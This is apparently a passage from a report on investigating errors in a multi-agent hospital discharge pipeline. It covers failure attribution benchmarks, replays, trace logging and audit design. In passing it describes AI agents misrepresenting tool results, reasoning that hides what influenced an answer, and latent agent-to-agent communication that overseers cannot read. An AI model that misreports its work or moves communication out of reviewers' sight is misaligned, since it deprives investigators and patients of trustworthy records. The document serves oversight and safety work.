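Participants in the Microsoft studies liked seeing the agent's assumptions, and some used them to find errors. In the aquarium task, only two of the 12 participants noticed the agent had assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. A line stating "assumes the family lives outside Washington" would have let the others judge the assumption without reading the trace.

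A record of what the agent looked for and failed to find is just as useful. One participant in the second study preferred the requirements list because it showed these gaps, while the other displays made the agent seem more confident than its work justified. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that used its general knowledge to answer a question about bars near a museum. A display of its evidence would contain no pages, so the reader would know that the answer needs checking.

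Such lists can also repeat the agent's errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote theirs by hand to match the trace, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. They suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. An automated version would also have to identify assumptions, and an agent that treats an old result as current may not list that as an assumption.

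### A display for the kidney value

The displays from these studies would give the discharge physician very different chances of seeing how old the kidney value is:

| Display | What she would see | Would she see the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Every search, message and tool result | Only if the trace keeps the original laboratory result and she finds it |
| Flowchart | Five sensible steps, including a dose check | No |
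| Citation | "Renal function normal" with a link | Only if the link leads to the laboratory result and she opens it |
| General requirement | "Dose checked against kidney function" with a green tick | No |
| Specific requirement | "Kidney function measured during this admission" with a red cross | She would see that the result is not current |
| Assumption | "Assumes kidney function is unchanged after 14 months" | Yes, if the system recognises the assumption |

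The simplest solution is to put the latest kidney value and its date beside the dose on the order. Ordinary software should fetch both directly from the laboratory system, because the agent that writes the summary has only what the earlier agents pass on. A direct search would find any newer result. If there was none, the line could read "Last measured 14 months ago; no result from this admission", and the physician could order a blood test before signing.

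This would give her a second source to compare with the order, and the comparison would take seconds. It works because the hospital already knows that this drug depends on kidney function. If the medication reconciler had left out one of the patient's other medicines, the kidney line would not reveal the omission, and she would need to check against something else, such as the list of medicines the patient was taking on admission.

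## Finding the agent and the step where an error entered

A line with the latest kidney value and its date would protect the next patient on this anticoagulant, but a hospital will only think to add it once someone has worked out what went wrong. This work, called failure attribution, takes people a long time, and software often gets it wrong. Experts can also disagree about which step caused a failure, even when they read the same trace.

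### The decisive error

Many studies use the definition of a "decisive error" from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). An agent's mistaken action in a failed run is a decisive error if the run would have succeeded with a correct action in its place, with every earlier step unchanged and the later steps allowed to adjust.

In symbols, Z(τ) is 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. The pair (i, t) stands for a mistake by agent i at step t, and τ^(i,t) is the run after the correction of that mistake. Then:

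Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0

An error is decisive if Δ(i,t) = 1. When a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the earliest one, the pair (i,t) with the smallest t.

In the discharge case, the record reader passes on a 14-month-old kidney value. With a current value, the medication reconciler would presumably have lowered the dose, so this error is decisive. The dose checker's failure to request the date is also decisive, because an objection at that point would have stopped the full dose. The record reader made the first error, so it is the responsible agent under this earliest-error rule.

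The same mistake is harmless in a patient whose kidney function has not changed. *MASIF* (2026) studies errors that do not decide the outcome and finds them in both successful and failed runs. An investigator who looks only at failed runs will miss the errors in successful ones.

The definition is harder to apply when a run contains two unrelated errors. Suppose the record reader picks up the old kidney value and the summary writer leaves out an allergy. Zhang and colleagues specify that the later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this adjustment also restores the allergy, so the record reader's error counts as decisive. In a real rerun, the summary writer might leave out the allergy again, in which case the run would still fail and neither error would be decisive on its own.

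If agents err independently, each at the assumed rate of 1%, two or more would err on the same discharge about once every five days. An investigator can avoid the problem by tracing the wrong dose and the missing allergy separately.

### When a later agent should have caught the mistake

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs for testing attribution methods. It uses a different rule, which attributes each failure to the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent is explicitly assigned to catch a mistake, the run can still recover until that agent misses it. For example, if one agent invents a fact and a verifier lets it through two steps later, the rule places the failure at the verifier's step.

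Under this missed-check rule, responsibility in the discharge case depends on the dose checker's job, which is to test each dose against the patient's data. If that includes making sure the data are current, the dose checker is responsible. If it only has to compare the dose with the value it receives, the record reader is responsible. The job description is unclear on this point, so two investigators could agree on every fact in the trace and still name different agents.

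The choice of rule affects the repair. An engineer who blames the record reader will make it fetch the latest result or pass on the date, which helps every agent that uses the value. An engineer who blames the dose checker will make it reject undated values, which also protects against old values from other sources. The hospital probably wants both repairs, but if the report names only one agent, engineers may repair only that one. If the two agents come from different companies, the rule also determines which company is held responsible for the error.

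Chen and colleagues apply their rule to software, but a hospital could easily apply it to the physician. She can stop the order until she signs it, so if she counts as the final check, every wrong discharge is her failure. That would hide the faulty record reader and make her the "moral crumple zone" that Passi and Singh describe.

A fairer incident report would record where the error entered and, separately, which later checks should have stopped it. It should also record whether the agent or person doing each check had the information needed to notice the error. The dose checker did not receive the date of the kidney value, and the physician's screen did not show it.

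### How long experts take and how often they disagree

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, a collection of logs from 184 failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems to answer questions, often by searching the web. Three experts on AI agents labelled the agent and step responsible for the failure in each log. This took 84.3 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log. If a hospital learned of all 9.8 wrong discharges a day and each took as long to investigate, the work would take nearly four and a half hours a day. The log of a run with five agents should be quicker to read than the longest logs in Who&When, which have 130 steps, but checking medical facts may take longer.

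The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels and disagreed about some of these before discussing them. Their written instructions also differed from the formal definition. When several agents had made mistakes, the experts had to choose the agent with the most serious one, which was not necessarily the earliest. They read the logs but did not rerun the systems to see whether a correction would have changed the result.

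The instructions also required them to name an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake, which could be misleading in practice. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs on another benchmark and set aside 12 because the agents' behaviour had not caused the failure. A hospital investigator must likewise be able to conclude that the laboratory entered a wrong result or that the connection to the patient record failed.

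Three experts also labelled the runs in TraceElephant, this time with full traces. Chen and colleagues measured the experts' agreement before any discussion using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised aiming for at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from values down to about 0.67. By that standard, a single expert's choice of agent is fairly reliable, but a second expert needs to check the choice of step.

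### The first automated attempts

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language model, GPT-4o, could do this work. They tried three methods:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names the agent and step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads the log in order and stops at the first step it considers wrong.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

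Reading the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, with an accuracy of 53.5%, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Going step by step worked best for finding the step, but was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Longer logs were harder, and all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps in logs with more than 90 steps.

The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. In the logs from one hand-built system, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible. A hospital could count how often a method blames each agent to decide which to examine first, even if many of the attributions were wrong.

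### The effect of a fuller trace

The logs in Who&When are output-only traces. Chen and colleagues estimate that for at least 21% of its failures, even a developer could not reliably find the source from these logs. For TraceElephant, they therefore recorded full traces and tested how much the extra information helped. The most accurate method that used only the trace let the model look up the inputs and outputs of individual steps. The table shows this method's results when the researchers removed parts of the trace.

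| What the trace contained | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata (such as the agents' instructions and the system's design) | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither metadata nor inputs | 54% | 17% |

With outputs alone, the results were close to those on Who&When. Since both studies mainly used GPT-4o, the fuller trace probably explains most of the improvement to 65.9% for finding the agent and 30.3% for finding the step.

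In the discharge case, the input that matters is the dated laboratory result that the record reader received. Without it, the trace looks normal.

Even with a full trace, early errors can be hard to find. In one of the three systems, the method found the decisive step in 52% of runs where that step fell in the last third, but in only 8% where it fell in the first third. Accuracy varied less with the step's position in the other two systems. If the discharge pipeline behaved like the system with the large gap, automated counts would understate the record reader's errors, because the record reader always acts first.

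When the method could also replay the run to check suspected errors, it found the right step in 33.3% of cases, or about six more of the 220 runs. For all of these scores, the model was given the correct answer to the task or told whether the work had passed its tests. Without that information, step accuracy fell to 26.1% with the trace alone and 27.6% with replay.

### Results with newer models and methods

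Newer models find the step more often. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five recent OpenAI and Anthropic models on logs from Who&When. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of the short logs and 25% to 39% of the long ones. Judging from the percentages, the test included only 28 long logs, so small differences between models mean little.

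Zheng and colleagues mainly studied whether models contain information about the failing step that they leave out of their answers. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the failing step from the activity inside seven small models. In one model, the probe found the step in 48% of the short logs, while the best of three ways of asking the model found it in 14%. They call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. Strengthening the connection between the parts of the model that locate the step and the parts that write the answer narrowed the gap, raising the score for the model's answers to 30%.

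However, the probe had an advantage because it was trained on labelled failures from the same collection, so it may have picked up patterns in those logs, such as where errors tend to occur. Both techniques also require access to a model's internals, which hospitals don't have when they use one through a vendor's service. For now, asking a leading model works about as well as probing a small one.

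How the trace is presented to a model also affects its accuracy. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) selects the steps that seem to have contributed to the final result and shows the model these in detail, with a brief overview of the rest. On the long logs in Who&When, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the right step 3% of the time when it read the whole log at once and 33% of the time with the selected steps.

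Their method did much worse on LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 traces with an average of 156 steps. It found the right step in at most 24% of these traces and came within five steps of it in 36%, so near misses were too rare to make up for the low accuracy. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) tested a small model, and many of the model's guesses on long logs were more than 30 steps from the labelled error.

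*BLADE* (2026) reports the highest average accuracy, 57.6% for the step and 66.8% for the agent across five sets of failures. A model given the whole trace at once reached 52.0% for the step on the same sets, so much of the high score may be due to the model and the choice of failures.

| Study | Failures tested | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
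| Chen and colleagues, full trace | TraceElephant | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, with replay | TraceElephant | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| *BLADE* | Five sets, some with planted errors | 66.8% | 57.6% |

The rows are not a ranking, because the studies used different failures and models. None of these tests involved clinical work. They also covered only runs already known to have failed, so they don't measure how well a model would notice that a discharge was wrong.

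Some newer benchmarks avoid uncertain labels by planting the errors, so the responsible step is known. *ReCast* (2026) describes one of them, Who&When Pro, whose creators inserted a single error into successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. But planted errors can leave clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that simple predictors that never compared one step with another could match or beat GPT-4.1 on this benchmark. A high score may therefore partly reflect an ability to spot errors that look out of place, and may not show that a method would catch an error like the old kidney value, which looks normal.

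Even a planted error can have more than one acceptable attribution, as *DeFA* (2026) reports for some runs in Who&When Pro. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that some datasets now record several plausible explanations and the experts' disagreements. Recording several explanations suits hospital incidents better than assigning a single label, since the discharge error has at least two defensible labels.

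At these accuracy rates, investigators can use an automated attribution to decide where to look first, but they would need further checks before changing an agent or blaming a supplier.

### Tracing the wrong dose backwards

A human investigator can work backwards from the error. She should start with one specific wrong element, here the full dose of the anticoagulant, and use a source outside the pipeline, such as a new blood test, to establish what it should have been. "The discharge was wrong" is too broad a starting point, because different agents may have handled different parts of the summary and order.

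She then goes back one handoff at a time. At each agent she compares the output with the input and asks whether one follows from the other. She also checks that the input matches its source, which is either the previous agent's output or the patient record. In the discharge case, she would find this:

| Agent | What it produced | What it received | Does the output follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order drafter | Order for the full dose | List of medicines with the full dose | Yes |
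| Summary writer | "Renal function normal" | "Pass" from the dose checker | Only if the check used current data |
| Dose checker | "Pass" | Full dose and an undated kidney value | Only if the value is current |
| Medication reconciler | Full dose | Undated kidney value | Only if the value is current |
| Record reader | Undated kidney value | Laboratory result from 14 months ago | No, the date is missing |

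The first doubtful step the reviewer meets is the summary writer's, but that agent only repeated an assumption the earlier agents had made. If she stopped at the dose checker, she would find a missed check but not the source of the old value. She should keep tracing back until she reaches information that came from outside the agents, and note the missed checks on the way.

She has to follow the handoffs, because a search for the kidney value would miss the later agents. Luo and colleagues' method starts from the final result and follows both handoffs and recurring numbers and phrases. When they removed both the selection of steps and the way the steps were presented, one model's accuracy on Who&When fell from 46.7% to 39.1%. This suggests that the method helps software find errors, but they did not test it with people.

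If an automated check raised an alarm during the run, the investigator should verify its cause too. In the simulated hospital triage workflow that Elina tested, she could not attribute 16 of the 22 halts to a verified error. The first version of her paper counted any early halt in that workflow as a caught error, and she corrected this after reviewing the halts by hand.

### Testing the explanation with a replay

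Reading backwards gives the investigator an explanation, but it doesn't show that correcting the old value would have changed the dose. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a finished transcript isn't enough to tell a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred in the same run. They want researchers to restore the run at the point in question, change only the suspected cause and let the agents continue.

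In the discharge case, the investigator could replace the old kidney value with a current one and restart the pipeline just after the record reader. If the medication reconciler then lowers the dose, she has good evidence that the old value caused the error. She should do this in a test copy of the system so the order drafter cannot send a real prescription.

She could also run a second test, keeping the old value but adding its date. If the dose checker still returns "pass", it does not use dates, and changing only the record reader to include them would not protect the next patient. Both tests correct the record reader's output, but they lead to different conclusions about what to repair.

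Research tools can automate this kind of test. *Dittany* (2026) describes DoVer, which tests explanations of a failure by making a targeted change and running the system again. In the replay method of Chen and colleagues, a model generates a list of up to three suspect steps, with a proposed correct output for each. The method then changes the input to a suspect step to steer the agent away from the mistake, and tracks the next three steps.

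The replay does not continue to the end of the run, because many failures came from problems in the system's design that one correction might not overcome, and because random differences build up over a longer run. It can therefore show that a correction improved the next few steps, but not that the correction would have made the whole run succeed. With only five agents, the hospital can replay the discharge to the end and check the dose.

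### Why a replay can mislead

A language model may give different answers to the same input, so a replay can succeed by luck. Suppose the dose checker requests the missing date in 30% of runs with no correction. An irrelevant change would appear to fix the dose in 30% of replays. If the investigator tried three irrelevant changes once each, the chance that at least one would seem to work would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

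A single corrected replay that produces the right dose is weak evidence that the correction made the difference, so she can run the replay several times with the correction and several times without it. If the full dose appears in seven of ten uncorrected replays and none of ten corrected ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Setting the model to be as predictable as possible helps but does not guarantee identical answers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a model hosted by another company, using the same random seed (a number meant to make random choices repeatable). None of the four answers they could compare matched the original, while all 34 matched on a system they controlled. Four comparisons are too few to estimate how often hosted models vary, but they show that a hospital cannot assume a replay will be exact.

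Replays can also agree with one another and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed this in a simulated environment without a language model, where tools failed at random. They saved the state of the run at 24 points, restored each one five times and let it continue. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls would fail. When the researchers saved that too, all the copies matched the original.

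The differences never changed the final result in this experiment, because the program kept trying until each tool worked, so it is unclear how often an inexact replay would lead an investigator to the wrong agent. The unedited replays are still a useful check, provided she compares them with the original trace as well as with one another. If they do not reproduce the full dose most of the time, something relevant is probably missing from the restored run.

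In a hospital, the missing element may be the patient record as it was on the day of discharge. The patient has since bled and had new blood tests. If the investigator reruns the record reader on today's record, it may pick up a recent kidney value, and the error will disappear even though nobody has fixed anything. She needs the version the agent read, which is available only if the trace kept a copy or the record system can restore it.

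When the replays confirm that the old value caused the wrong dose, she can search other traces for kidney values that were out of date at discharge. That search should include patients who received the right dose despite the same mistake.

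## What agent traffic can show and what to log

Reviewers can search for other patients with old kidney values only if the traces include the date of each value. A developer has to set this up in advance, because the software that runs the agents otherwise discards much of what passes between them. Even a complete log leaves some questions unanswered, such as why an agent made a particular decision.

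### More messages than anyone can read

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI-testing organisation METR, describes a July 2026 security incident in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 580 hours to read all the messages and files, or more than 14 weeks of full-time work.

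The discharge pipeline is far smaller, but its thousand outputs a day are only a small part of its traffic. If each agent reads the equivalent of 20 pages of the patient's record per case, the inputs alone come to 20,000 pages a day. A log this size is useful mainly for searching and for investigating single cases.

### Inputs that exist only for a moment

A language model normally keeps no memory between requests, so at each step the software around it assembles a new input from the agent's instructions, earlier messages, retrieved documents and search results. That input is lost after the model answers unless something saves it. Mitchell and colleagues also note that the details a reviewer needs are spread across components that can change or disappear.

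An engineer can't reliably rebuild an agent's input later. The software may have shortened a long record to fit the model's limit, or a colleague may have changed the agent's instructions since. Chen and colleagues had to rerun the original system to show what was missing from one log that recorded only outputs.

To collect their own traces, they placed a small program between the agents and the models to copy every request and response. This records what the models received and requires no changes to the agents. A hospital could do the same for the agents it runs itself.

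### Shared memory that changes

Some systems, including Microsoft's orchestrator, give their agents a shared memory. Suppose the record reader stores the old kidney value there at 10:02, the dose checker reads it at 10:03, and a new laboratory result replaces it at 10:10. An investigator who opens the memory that afternoon finds a dose that doesn't fit the current value, and may well blame the dose checker for a mistake it did not make.

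To prevent this, the log has to record every change to the memory and which version each agent read. It has to do the same for the patient record, because staff add results and correct entries while the agents work.

### Agents run by another company

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for recording what software does. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* distinguishes agents that run inside the customer's program from remote agents that another service runs. With a remote agent, the hospital can log the request it sends and the reply it receives, but the steps in between take place on the other company's computers.

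A single trace can include those steps too, since OpenTelemetry's *Overview* describes traces that cross network and security boundaries. But the other company has to record its steps under the hospital's case identifier and share them. A hospital can require this in the contract.

The log may not identify the model correctly. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that the logging software infers the provider it records and can be wrong, because some services pass requests on to other companies' models. A hospital that bought its dose checker from a second supplier to get an independent check might therefore be using the same model twice without knowing it.

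### Agents that exchange numbers instead of text

Most agents send one another ordinary text, which reviewers can read. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 methods that let agents exchange a model's internal numbers instead. This can save the time agents spend writing and processing messages, and it can preserve information that a short message leaves out, such as the sender's uncertainty.

People cannot read these numbers. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a team of four agents in which only the last one writes text. If a discharge pipeline were built this way, a reviewer could read the order but not the handoffs between agents.

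Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether such numbers carry specific facts. In the systems they studied, the sender gives the receiver its key-value cache, the numbers a model computes from the text it has processed and reuses as it continues. The sender read four invented pairs of names and code words. The only text the receiver saw was a question about one pair, with four possible answers.

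With the right cache, the main test model answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from an irrelevant list, it was right 23% to 25% of the time, about as often as guessing. When the researchers swapped in the cache from a different question, about 64% of the answers matched the wrong list. In a hospital, a similar mix-up could lead to one patient's dose being based on another patient's results, and the error would not show in any message.

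However, the cache does not always carry useful facts. On medical exam questions, which the receiver could often answer alone, blanking the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, but swapping it for the cache from another question lowered accuracy by only 0.4. The receiver evidently needed a normal-looking cache more than it needed the right one. Better overall accuracy therefore does not show that a patient's facts are getting through, and an engineer who wants to check has to run a swap test.

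These research systems ran on fairly small open models, and the methods need access to the internals of both models. A hospital that uses commercial models over the internet is unlikely to encounter these methods yet. Liu recommends text wherever people need to oversee the work. A hospital can require readable text at every handoff when it buys a system.

### Reasoning that does not match the decision

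Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a log can include this text, but it does not necessarily explain the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that a stated step should count only if it affected the answer. If someone replaces the step with its opposite and the model still gives the same answer, the step was irrelevant.

Many of the reasons models give for medical answers fail a similar test. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 medical exam questions and had them name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. In a question about a newborn, for example, one model cited both facial malformations and a heart defect, but only removing the heart defect changed its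 answer.

The test probably underestimates how many of the reasons mattered. If three findings point to the same disease, removing any one of them should leave a correct answer unchanged. The test also counts changes that happen because a model is inconsistent.

Both problems could help explain why removing a concept changed wrong answers more often than right ones (39.8% versus 21.2%). Bolla and colleagues instead suggest that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports a similar result from a small study of multiple-choice questions, where only about 10% of the reasoning steps individually affected the answer.

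Models can also leave out something that did influence them. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight models questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 responses, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the model's reasoning and its visible answer for words related to the hint:

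| Where the hint appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A log of the answers alone would therefore contain no sign of the hint in about 67% of these responses. Adding the reasoning would reduce this to about 12%. The share of responses with a sign of the hint only in the reasoning ranged from 20% to 95% across models.

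These figures are a rough guide. A model can mention a professor without stating that the professor's view decided its answer, and a word search misses paraphrases. Some models might also have given the same wrong answer without a hint. Still, the figures are a good reason to log the reasoning whenever the supplier provides it, and to treat it as a lead to check.

In the discharge case, the dose checker might write "kidney function normal, full dose suitable" even if it passes any dose that matches the patient's previous prescription. An engineer can test for this by repeating the check several times with a much lower kidney function value and everything else unchanged. If the dose still passes, the kidney value did not decide the result. She needs the agent's exact input to run this test.

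### Traces and spans

OpenTelemetry's *Traces* describes a trace as a collection of spans. A span records one piece of work, such as an agent's turn or a laboratory search. It has a name, start and end times, its own identifier and the identifier of the trace it belongs to. It can also have a parent span, which records the larger piece of work. Named fields called attributes hold further details.

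In the discharge pipeline, the whole discharge would be one span, with the five agents' spans under it and the laboratory search under the record reader's span. This tree shows which tasks were part of which, but it may not show whose output an agent used. The dose checker and the record reader have the same parent, so the log needs a separate entry to record that the dose checker's kidney value came from the record reader.

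OpenTelemetry also lets software link spans in different traces. A hospital could use this to connect a discharge with events that happen after the run ends, such as a pharmacist changing the dose the next morning.

Each span also has a status, but it covers only technical failures, such as a server that does not respond. All five agents in the discharge case finished normally, so a monitoring screen that counts failed spans would show no problem.

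### What the OpenTelemetry conventions leave out

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define standard names for log fields, so that records from different products can be combined. The fields include the agent's name and version, the model requested, the model that responded, the tool used and the data source.

By default, however, they leave out the content. OpenTelemetry recommends that software not record instructions, inputs or outputs unless the customer chooses to, because they are often large and sensitive. Recording what an agent sends to a tool and what it gets back is also optional. With the default settings, the hospital would have even less information than an output-only trace contains. It would learn that the record reader ran for four seconds on a certain model, but not what it read or wrote.

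The conventions are also unfinished. They moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release there by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the software company TrueFoundry. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms the move.

Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. Existing logging tools are supposed to keep their old format until the customer switches. Two agents in one pipeline may therefore store the same information under different names, and a search that uses only one name will miss the other agent's records. The hospital should record which version each agent uses and repeat a test search after every update.

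OpenTelemetry's conventions are still a sensible starting point, because a hospital that invents its own format will have more trouble combining logs from several suppliers. But a hospital that uses them will have to add clinical fields. For example, the conventions list an identifier and a relevance score as the minimum for a retrieved document, and neither shows when a laboratory took a blood sample.

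### What to record at each handoff

Each entry in the log should help answer a question that a reviewer or investigator is likely to ask:

| What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Case, step and parent-step identifiers, and the earlier steps whose output the agent used | How did this result come about? |
| Agent version, instructions version, model requested and model that responded | Did something change before the errors began? |
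| Full input, including the version of any shared memory | What information did the agent have? |
| Full output, and the reasoning if available | What did the agent pass on, and what reasons did it give? |
| Tool call and raw result | What did the agent search for, and what did the search return? |
| Source and date of each clinical fact | Where did this value come from, and how old was it? |
| Checks applied, the values they used and their results | Could this check have found the error? |
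| Human decision, its time, any changes and what was on the screen | What could the reviewer have known? |

The raw result has to come directly from the laboratory system or other tool, not from the agent's account of its search. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can misrepresent what a tool returned.

The log entry for a check should state what the agent tested. An investigator who reads only "Dose check: pass" can't tell whether the agent checked the dose against the patient's kidney function, weight and other medicines, or just against a standard maximum.

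The log should keep the text and values that were on the screen when the physician signed. Without this record, if the hospital later adds the date of the kidney value to the screen, an investigator might assume that she saw the date and ignored it. Recording her changes also helps investigators find the source of errors she catches. If she lowers the dose because she remembers the patient from the ward, someone can trace that change back to the old kidney value.

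### The source and date of each clinical fact

Ordinary logs automatically record when the agent retrieved a laboratory result. In the discharge case, that date alone would make a 14-month-old value look current. The log therefore needs a separate field for the date the laboratory took the sample, and software should copy that date directly from the laboratory system.

Every handoff should include the laboratory result's value, unit, sample date and identifier. When the summary writer turns the value into "renal function normal", the log can store the result's identifier with that phrase. A reader could then trace the phrase to the laboratory result in one step, without going back through four agents.

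Software can record which facts were in an agent's input, but not which of them the agent relied on. The agent's own list of sources may be as unreliable as its stated reasoning. The log should therefore list the facts in the input separately from those the agent cited. An investigator can use the first list to find every case that an old value might have affected, and the second to decide which of those cases to examine first.

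### The discharge case in two logs

The simplified log below shows how the old value would appear in a full trace. The laboratory reports kidney function as an eGFR, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood. A value of 92 is normal.

```
CASE 0417, discharge on 5 October 2026

Step 1  Record reader, version 2.3
        Tool call:   search laboratory record for eGFR
        Raw result:  eGFR 92, sample taken 4 August 2025,
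                     result L-20817
        Output:      eGFR 92

Step 2  Medication reconciler, version 1.8
        Input:       eGFR 92 (from step 1)
                     anticoagulant, full dose (admission list)
        Output:      continue anticoagulant, full dose

Step 3  Dose checker, version 3.1
        Input:       eGFR 92 (from step 1)
                     anticoagulant, full dose (from step 2)
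        Check:       dose against eGFR
        Output:      pass

Step 4  Summary writer, version 2.0
        Input:       anticoagulant, full dose (from step 2)
                     dose check: pass (from step 3)
        Output:      "Renal function normal"

Step 5  Order drafter, version 1.4
        Input:       anticoagulant, full dose (from step 2)
        Output:      draft order, anticoagulant, full dose

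Step 6  Physician
        On screen:   summary and draft order
        Decision:    signed after 2 min 40 s, no changes
```

The sample date appears only once, in the raw result of step 1, where an investigator can compare it with the date of discharge.

An output-only trace of the same case would look like this:

```
CASE 0417, discharge on 5 October 2026

Step 1  Record reader:          eGFR 92
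Step 2  Medication reconciler:  continue anticoagulant, full dose
Step 3  Dose checker:           pass
Step 4  Summary writer:         "Renal function normal"
Step 5  Order drafter:          draft order, anticoagulant, full dose
```

The entries in this shorter log are consistent with each other, and they would look the same if the patient had had blood drawn that morning. The investigator could still find the old value in the patient record, but only if she already suspected that the value was old.

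The full trace is also incomplete, because it contains only what the search of the laboratory system returned. If the search missed a newer result, she would have to find it in the patient record.

### Patient privacy

A full trace contains large parts of the patient's record, often several times, because each agent's input may repeat them. Without further precautions, the log becomes a second medical record that engineers and outside suppliers can read.

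For systems in live use with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and keeping only references to it in the trace. The hospital can then show engineers the structure of the run (which agents ran, in what order and for how long) and let only a few investigators see the patient's data. Engineers will sometimes have to wait for someone to open the content, but they can diagnose most technical faults without it.

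The hospital could also store only a reference to each laboratory result in the patient record. This avoids copying the data again, but it works only if the record system can restore the result as it was on the day of discharge.

Removing personal details from a trace can also remove evidence of an error. The "safe harbor" method, commonly used in the United States to make health records anonymous, keeps only the year of each date. The two dates in the discharge log would become 2025 and 2026, which could be a day apart or almost two years apart. The software should therefore calculate the age of each result before removing the dates, so that the anonymous version still includes "14 months old at discharge".

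### Storage and retention

Storage is unlikely to be the main cost for a pipeline of this size. If one discharge produces a megabyte of text, 200 discharges a day produce about 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Medical images would need far more space, but the trace can link to them in the hospital's image archive.

Some settings that save space would be harmful here. Many monitoring systems keep only a sample of their traces. If the hospital kept one in ten, it probably would not have kept the trace for the anticoagulant case. OpenTelemetry also allows logging software to shorten long messages, which could remove the sample date from the end of a laboratory result.

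The hospital also has to decide how long to keep traces. The patient's family doctor saw the bleeding after two weeks, so a log deleted after seven days would have been gone by then. Keeping traces longer also helps the hospital find other patients affected by the record reader's errors. At the assumed error rate of 1%, the record reader makes two consequential errors a day, so 30 days of traces would contain about 60 and a year about 730.

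But every extra month of storage increases how much patient data a breach could expose. One compromise is to keep full content for a year and then only the structure, the versions, and the age of each clinical fact. The hospital would have to adjust these periods to meet any legal record-keeping duties.

### Protecting the log from changes

Investigators can rely on a log only if they know that nobody has altered it. Agents should not be able to edit their own traces, so a separate program should write the log to storage that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. Staff whose decisions appear in the log should not be able to edit it either.

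The hospital can add a check that reveals later changes. For each entry, software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the text changes. If r_n is entry number n and H is the function that calculates the code, then:

h_n = H(r_n, h_(n−1))

Because each code depends on the previous one, changing an old entry makes its code and all later codes wrong. Someone with full access could recalculate the whole series, so the hospital should regularly store the latest code somewhere that person cannot reach. Reviewers can use the codes to check whether an entry has changed since the system wrote it, but not whether it was accurate.

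Ordinary monitoring software does not provide this protection by default. OpenTelemetry's method for storing content separately lets a program change the text before the system records it. This helps with removing names, but the recorded input may then differ from what the agent received. The log should mark every removal so that an investigator does not assume that a deleted date was never there.

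### Logs that nobody reads

A hospital can meet all of these requirements and still learn nothing if nobody uses the log. Reading traces at random is a slow way to find errors. The experts who labelled failed runs needed about 27 minutes per log. At that speed, reading ten discharge traces a week would take four and a half hours. Fewer than one in twenty would contain a consequential error, so a reader would come across one about every two weeks and might not recognise it.

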